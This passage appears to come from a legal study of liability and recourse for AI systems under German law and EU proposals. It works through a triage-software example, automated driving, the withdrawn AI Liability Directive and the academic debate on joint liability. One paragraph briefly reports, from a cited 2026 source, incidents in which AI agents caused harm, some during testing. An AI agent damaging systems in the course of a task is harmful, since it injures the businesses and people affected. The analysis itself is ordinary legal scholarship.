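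If the maker had to pay €300,000 and could recover nothing from the employer, it would bear €120,000 for the employer's mistake. If it could recover the €120,000, the employer would pay for the accident despite the exemption. German courts avoid both results by cutting the worker's claim against the maker to €180,000. They call this a disturbed joint debt (gestörte Gesamtschuld).

The same reasoning applied in the roofer's case of 2005. Under § 840(2), the shielded workers would have borne the whole loss internally, because the general contractor's fault was only presumed. The contractor's debt to the roofer was reduced by the workers' share, so it owed nothing unless it had breached a duty of its own. If an AI system, rather than the workers, had left the opening unsecured, there would be no shielded worker whose share could reduce the contractor's debt. The roofer would have to prove the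 contractor's own breach from the start.

It is doubtful that courts may still make this cut under the new Product Liability Act, because Article 13(1) of the directive and § 14(2) of the act rule out reductions for a third party's conduct. The exception covers only fault by the injured person or someone for whom that person is responsible, and a worker isn't responsible for the employer. Article 15 also bars national law from limiting the manufacturer's liability towards the injured person.

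The robot's maker can reply that Article 13(1) does not affect national rules on recourse, and that the German cut exists only because recourse is blocked. It can also argue that, without the cut, an accident insurer funded by employers could recover from the maker even the part of the loss that an employer caused. The insurer takes over the worker's claim to the extent of its benefits, and Article 5 of the directive allows those who take over a claim to bring it.

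These arguments about fairness are good, but they are hard to reconcile with the directive's text. The cut reduces what the injured person can claim, which Article 13(1) forbids, and the directive contains no exception for accidents at work. The maker therefore probably owes the full €300,000 under the new act. Since § 104 still protects the employer, the maker could not recover the employer's €120,000 from it. The cut would still apply to fault-based claims under § 823, which the directive doesn't govern. The previous directive of 1985 contained a similar prohibition, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what it means for the German rule.

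### Recourse in automated driving

After a road accident, the injured person usually doesn't have to work out whether the driver or the software made the mistake, because the car's keeper is liable without fault. The keeper must have insurance, and the injured person can claim directly from the insurer. The insurer pays and can then seek a contribution from anyone else who is liable.

The German government expects this to continue under the new act. In its example of the failed navigation service, the motor insurer can compensate the injured person and then take recourse against the car maker and the service provider. The keeper's recourse claims pass to the insurer under insurance law. If the keeper did nothing wrong, only the general danger of operating a car counts against them. If a court set the keeper's share of a €200,000 loss at one tenth for this danger, the insurer would bear €20,000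 and recover €180,000 from the two companies according to their shares.

A motor insurer is better placed to do this than a single clinic. It handles many accidents, can spot a fault that recurs in one model of car and can afford technical experts. German road traffic law also requires cars with highly or fully automated driving functions to record when control passes between the driver and the system. These records show whether the driver or the system was in control, but not why the system failed.

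But recourse isn't always worth the expense. An expert report on driving software can easily cost more than repairing a bumper, so in small cases motor insurance will probably absorb the cost of software defects, and car owners will pay for it through their premiums. The new act also doesn't cover damage to the defective car itself, so an insurer that has paid for that damage needs a different claim against the maker.

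### Proving what the model contributed

The clinic has to prove both that the integrator and the developer are liable and any facts that would give them more than equal shares. If it proves only that all three are liable, it recovers €400,000 instead of the €480,000 in the example. Running the patient's description through the model again may prove little, because the model may give a different answer or the developer may have replaced it. The clinic therefore needs the original request, the answer and the exact version of the model, and would be wise to secure access to these in its contract with the integrator.

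A judgment for the patient against the clinic doesn't normally bind the other companies. The clinic can change this by serving them with a third-party notice (Streitverkündung) during the patient's lawsuit. They can then join the case, and if the clinic later seeks recourse from them, they generally can't dispute the findings on which the judgment rests. But if the nurse's mistake is enough to decide the patient's case, the court may make no findings about the model.

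It therefore matters whether the clinic can use the disclosure rules and presumptions of §§ 19 and 20. It probably can for the transferred claim, because this is still the patient's claim under the new act, and Article 5(2) of the directive expressly allows a person to whom the claim has passed to bring it. The clinic also knows as little as the patient about how the model works internally, which weakens the objection that these rules exist to protect injured people rather than clinics with legal departments.

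The clinic's own claim under § 426(1) is for contribution rather than for damages under the act. Wagner notes that the right to disclosure apparently doesn't extend even to an injured person who sues a manufacturer for fault under § 823, and calls such distinctions absurd. On that reading, the clinic's claim is unlikely to qualify for disclosure. Even where the presumptions apply, they help establish that the developer is liable, but not whether its share is 10% or 50%.

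### Time limits

The transferred claim is easier to prove but may expire sooner. Its three-year period under § 16 depends on the patient's knowledge, not the clinic's. If the patient learns of the defect and the developer's role in June 2027 and sues only the clinic, the claim against the developer expires in June 2030, and a clinic that pays in 2031 receives a time-barred claim.

The clinic's own contribution claim has a separate limitation period, which can also start before the clinic pays. The Federal Court of Justice decided on 18 June 2009 (VII ZR 167/08) that the contribution claim arises with the joint debt, and that a single limitation period applies whether the debtor demands help with paying the injured person or reimbursement afterwards. The period is three years from the end of the year in which the claim arose and the debtor learned the relevant facts, or missed them through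 gross negligence. The relevant facts are those that make both the debtor and the other company liable to the injured person, and those that justify recourse.

So if the clinic knows by December 2027 that the model dropped the symptom, its own claim expires at the end of 2030, even if the patient's lawsuit is still going on. If the clinic doesn't discover the model's part until 2029, it has until the end of 2032. A third-party notice suspends the period, and so can negotiations between the companies.

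### Recourse against a foreign developer

If the developer is based in the United States, a German court uses Article 20 of the EU's Rome II Regulation to decide which country's recourse rules apply. The law that governs the paying debtor's liability to the injured person also governs its recourse against the others. German law normally governs the clinic's liability for an injury in Germany, so § 426 applies to its recourse wherever the developer is based. The Rome I Regulation has a similar rule for contractual liability.

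The order of payment can also affect which law governs recourse. Suppose the patient is a tourist who lives in France, and the developer and the integrator also sell their products there. French law would probably govern the two companies' product liability, while German law governs the clinic's liability. German law then determines the recourse if the clinic pays first, and French law does if the developer pays first. If a US developer has no assets in Europe, the clinic would still have to ask an American court to enforce its German judgment.

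## EU proposals on AI liability and the dispute over joint liability

If the triage software consulted two models and the logs are gone, German law may leave the patient without a claim against either developer. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), an early plan for AI liability in the EU, contains a rule for such cases. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, a group of independent experts, wrote it for the European Commission.

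### Suppliers of one technological unit

The rule covers businesses that cooperate, by contract or in a similar way, to supply the parts of one "commercial and technological unit". The injured person must show that at least one part caused the harm in a way that leads to liability, but does not have to show which one. Every supplier who might be responsible then owes the full sum.

The experts give the example of a smart alarm that fails to alert the police during a burglary. One company made the alarm, another made the smart home system and a third runs the software platform behind it. If the installer did nothing wrong and nobody can tell which of the three products failed, the homeowner can claim full compensation from any of the three companies. An internet provider whose connection dropped would normally stay outside the unit, because the alarm would have worked with any other provider's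 connection.

Joint marketing, technical interdependence and the exclusivity of the combination all count towards finding a unit. A developer and an integrator that advertise the triage software together would probably form one. If the integrator can easily switch to a competitor's model, the developer looks more like the internet provider. This is a weakness of the test, since an interchangeable model can cause just as much harm.

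The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies feared that without joint liability, companies would split their systems into separate parts to obscure who caused the harm. It also considered suppliers best able to control how their products interact and to agree in advance who pays for accidents. But under joint liability, a developer may have to pay for another company's mistake and never recover the money because it can't prove whose mistake it was.

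The group's recourse rule would help the clinic. Debtors would normally owe each other only their own shares, but members of a unit would be jointly liable for their combined share to a debtor outside the unit who has paid. With the shares assumed earlier, the clinic could claim €480,000 from the developer alone. If the integrator were insolvent, the clinic would bear €120,000 instead of the €240,000 under German law.

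For operators of risky technology, the experts wanted liability without fault, but only for the operator with more control over the risk.

### Parliament's plan for operators

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) contains a draft regulation that would have made all operators of an AI system jointly and severally liable. A frontend operator controls a risk of the system and benefits from its use, as the clinic does. A backend operator continuously shapes the technology and provides data and essential support, as a company that hosts a model might.

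For AI systems listed as high-risk, only force majeure would have excused the operator. The proposed law would have capped compensation for death or injury at €2 million and required operators to have insurance. For other systems, it would have presumed the operator's fault. The operator could have escaped liability by proving, for example, that it had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed all updates.

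If triage software had been on the list, the clinic would have owed the patient €600,000 even if its staff had done everything right. Under German law it owes nothing in that case. The draft left backend operators to product liability law where that law already covered them. Because product liability law now covers software, the clinic would often be the only operator still subject to the draft's joint liability, alongside makers liable under product liability law.

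Under the draft, operators would have divided the cost according to their control over the risk. Control is easier to establish in advance than fault, for instance from contracts. But if a nurse hears slurred speech and ignores it, a German court can raise the clinic's share, whereas the draft mentions only control. An operator could also have sought recourse only after the injured person had received full compensation. A clinic that had paid €400,000 and then run out of money would therefore have had no claim, although § 426 BGB lets it recover what it paid beyond its own share of €120,000.

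### Help with proof: the AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, a more modest measure that dealt only with proof in fault-based claims outside contract. The Commission limited it in this way because most businesses in its consultation considered strict liability disproportionate. It postponed a decision on strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators until a review five years after the rules were to take effect. The proposal expressly left the distribution of liability among several wrongdoers to national law, so German courts would have continued to apply §§ 840 and 426 BGB.

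The directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. It went further than § 19 of the new Product Liability Act in letting an injured person apply for an order before suing anyone, once the company had refused a request for the evidence. A patient suing only the clinic could also have obtained documents from the integrator if the clinic didn't have them. An order against the model developer would have been harder to get, because the orders were aimed at providers and users of the high-risk system itself. If a defendant disobeyed an order, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached the duty of care in question.

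The directive's second tool was a presumption of causation. Suppose a supermarket's cleaning robot runs into a customer, and the supermarket had skipped the weekly cleaning of the robot's camera that the instructions require. The customer would have had to establish three things:

1. The supermarket breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm. The skipped cleaning qualifies, but a failure to file paperwork with an authority would not.
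2. The breach is reasonably likely to have influenced what the robot did. A dirty camera can easily make a robot miss a person.
3. The robot's failure to stop caused the injury.

The court would then have presumed that the dirty camera made the robot fail to stop. The supermarket could have rebutted this, for example with clear camera images from the moment of the accident. For high-risk systems, the presumption would not have applied if the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence. For all other systems, it would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

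In a German claim under § 823(1) BGB, the customer must convince the court that the dirty camera caused the harm. German courts sometimes infer this from experience, especially when someone broke a safety rule and the danger it was meant to prevent then occurred. With a new AI system there may be little experience to rely on, so a court might not draw the inference. The directive would have given claimants a right to that inference.

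The proposed directive would have done less for the stroke patient. According to its recitals, it did not cover harm from a human decision for which the AI had only provided information or advice. The European Commission reasoned that causation in such cases is no harder to prove than when no AI is involved. This exclusion would have applied if a nurse read the rating and decided that the patient could wait. The directive would have covered software that assigned places in the queue by itself. Even then, the patient would have had to prove that the delay caused the paralysis, whereas German law already presumes causation for gross errors in treatment.

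The presumption could have applied to several defendants at once. If the robot's maker had also neglected a duty, the customer could have relied on the presumption against both companies, and § 840(1) would have made them joint debtors. The directive would have left the rule on joint debt unchanged, but it might have made more companies joint debtors.

### Withdrawal and calls for a new law

Work on the proposal stopped until the EU had adopted the AI Act. In September 2024, a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee then recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI and turning it into a regulation on software liability, according to the Parliament's history of the file, *AI liability directive*.

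The Commission announced the withdrawal of its proposed AI Liability Directive on 11 February 2025, in the annexes to its *Commission work programme 2025* (2025). It gave "no foreseeable agreement" as its reason and said it would consider a new proposal or another approach. The announcement followed an AI summit in Paris at which US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European regulation. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American pressure may have played a part, but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

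IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, also argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules. Her argument has some basis, since member states could have kept rules more favourable to claimants. But without the directive, each country keeps its existing fault rules, which are no more uniform.

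Critics quoted in ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* called the decision a "strategic mistake", while industry representatives hoped for less patchy AI rules. Parliament was also divided, and its internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary in May 2025. The withdrawal became official with a notice of 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). On 3 December, the legal affairs committee rejected a proposal to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

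Interest in AI liability revived in autumn 2026. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir 2026) links this to incidents in which AI agents caused harm, some of them during testing. Product liability law leaves a gap in such cases, because a manufacturer is generally not liable for a product that it has not yet put on the market or into service, and companies cannot claim under that law anyway. A business whose systems an AI agent damages during a test therefore has to prove fault.

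*European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reported that members of the European Parliament called for the directive's revival, while the Commission defended the withdrawal. A few days later, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a split among the parties that support the Commission's president. One Green member remarked that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes in your house. The comparison works better for product liability, which now treats software much like a charger, than for a directive about proving the fault of users.

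### Does joint liability help when the cause is unknown?

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini 2025), a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, raised a more basic objection to joint liability in the dispute over the directive, calling for a single operator to be strictly liable for high-risk AI. Bertolini opposed withdrawing the directive without a replacement but considered adopting it unchanged even worse, because that would add complexity and block a better law.

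The objection rests on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. In the textbook case, which resembles that of the two stone-throwers, two hunters fire and nobody knows whose bullet hit a man. With AI, Bertolini argues, it is more often as if nobody knew whether the man had been shot, attacked by a wolf or struck by a falling branch. For example, a driver with an AI-controlled artificial arm leaves the road and dies. The driver may have made a mistake, the arm may have misread a nerve signal, or a technician may have serviced it badly. Some of these things may never have happened. Joint liability doesn't help here, because it presupposes that each debtor is liable.

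German law has the same limit. Suppose the patient's slurred speech is missing from the clinic's records because either the nurse forgot to type it or the software lost it. § 830(1) sentence 2 BGB helps if two people acted wrongfully and the only uncertainty is which of them caused the harm. Here it is uncertain whether the nurse made any mistake and whether the software had any defect, so neither that rule nor § 840(1) helps. Under § 20 of the new Product Liability Act, the patient can try to show that a defect is likely, but this is difficult if it is equally plausible that the nurse made a mistake.

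Bertolini's objection is weaker as applied to the software companies. The integrator is liable for a defective product whether the flaw is in its own code or in the hosted model, so the patient doesn't have to find out which. To that extent, the patient can already claim against a single party, the integrator, as Bertolini wants.

Under the proposed alternative, the injured person would claim from the last business that used the AI system in dealing with them. In the clinic case, the clinic would owe €600,000 whether the nurse or the software lost the symptom. It could seek recourse from the integrator under product liability law or their contract, or it could insure itself and include the premium in its prices. Bertolini adds that a business facing many similar claims could bundle them in one lawsuit against the manufacturer.

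This would solve the patient's problem with the missing symptom but leave open whether faster treatment would have prevented the paralysis. The uncertainty about the software would move into the recourse claim, and if the clinic couldn't prove a defect, it would bear the entire loss. A large hospital group can spread such losses and spot a recurring error, whereas a small practice may see only one case. If the only debtor is insolvent and uninsured, the patient gets nothing.

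Bertolini would prefer to make both the provider and the deployer liable, and would allow joint liability between them as extra protection. The objection is therefore mainly to using joint liability instead of a clear rule on who is liable.

Bertolini also warns that if every operator were liable for all harm merely because it was an operator, each would need insurance for accidents it couldn't prevent. But the cost wouldn't simply triple with three operators, because the patient collects only once and an insurer that expects to recover part of its payment can charge less. The expense of administering the policies and arguing about recourse would multiply. The German rules limit the cost further, because each debtor needs its own ground of liability.

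### Makers, operators or the network

Bertolini names Gerhard Wagner as a dissenter. Wagner's *Liability Rules for the Digital Age* (2022) favours strict liability for manufacturers but opposes extending it to operators. With autonomous systems, control over safety moves from the user to the manufacturer, who designs the system and can correct an error in every copy. The clinic can't rewrite a language model, and fault-based liability already gives it a reason to train its nurses and check its procedures.

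The difference matters most for errors that aren't defects. Even good triage software will occasionally misjudge an unusual patient. If the staff took proper care, Wagner's approach leaves this patient without compensation, while Bertolini's makes the clinic pay. One argument for Wagner's result is that patients also bear the risk of a careful doctor's wrong diagnosis. The argument for Bertolini's is that whoever profits from the software should pay for its inevitable errors. The new German law is closer to Wagner's approach, since makers are liable without fault and deployers generally only for fault.

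In *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner consider cases where a person and an algorithm work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions to a decision. They would attribute the decision to the combination of the two and hold the network of businesses behind it liable.

For the missing symptom, this would make it unnecessary to choose between the nurse and the software. It would be enough that the two together produced a rating below the required standard. But it is difficult to decide who belongs to the network. The clinic and the integrator clearly do, but a developer that sells access to the same model to thousands of customers may not know that this clinic exists. Courts would have to answer much the same question as with the "commercial and technological unit" before any insurer could estimate the risk. German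 tort law would also need a new basis for such liability.

### Incentives, small firms and wealthy defendants

The economic case for joint liability is strongest when one of the companies can't pay. Suppose the developer could have prevented the patient's injury, a €600,000 loss, with tests costing €250,000. If it bears 30% of the loss, it would save only €180,000 by testing, so it has no financial reason to test. Joint liability doesn't change this while all the companies are solvent. But testing would also save the other two companies €420,000 between them, so all three would gain if they shared the cost of the tests.

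If the developer expects the integrator to be insolvent, the developer's burden under joint liability rises to €360,000, and the tests become worthwhile. If each company owed only its own share, the developer would still pay €180,000, and the patient would bear the integrator's €300,000 share.

Developers can object that they can't supervise every firm that builds on their models. Joint liability may also lead them to raise prices or refuse to supply uninsured small firms, which would be a burden, particularly for start-ups. But a developer can at least make medical use conditional on insurance, whereas an emergency patient can neither choose the integrator nor check its finances.

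A related complaint is that injured people will pursue the wealthiest company, however small its part. Joint liability does allow this, but wealth alone doesn't make a company liable, and one that pays more than its share can recover the excess from the others if they can pay. The complaint is most convincing where a company may not have caused the harm at all. Here the Principles of European Tort Law, a model code written by academics, make each possible wrongdoer liable only in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. If two models were equally likely to have caused it, each developer would owe €300,000. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies considered this fairer overall, but worse for injured people, who would have to collect from each company and bear the risk of its insolvency.

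The EU chose a narrower form of protection for small software makers, the waiver of recourse, which leaves the injured person's claims intact. Wagner wrote the opinion on such waivers for the Bundestag legal affairs committee's hearing on the German bill on 13 April 2026.
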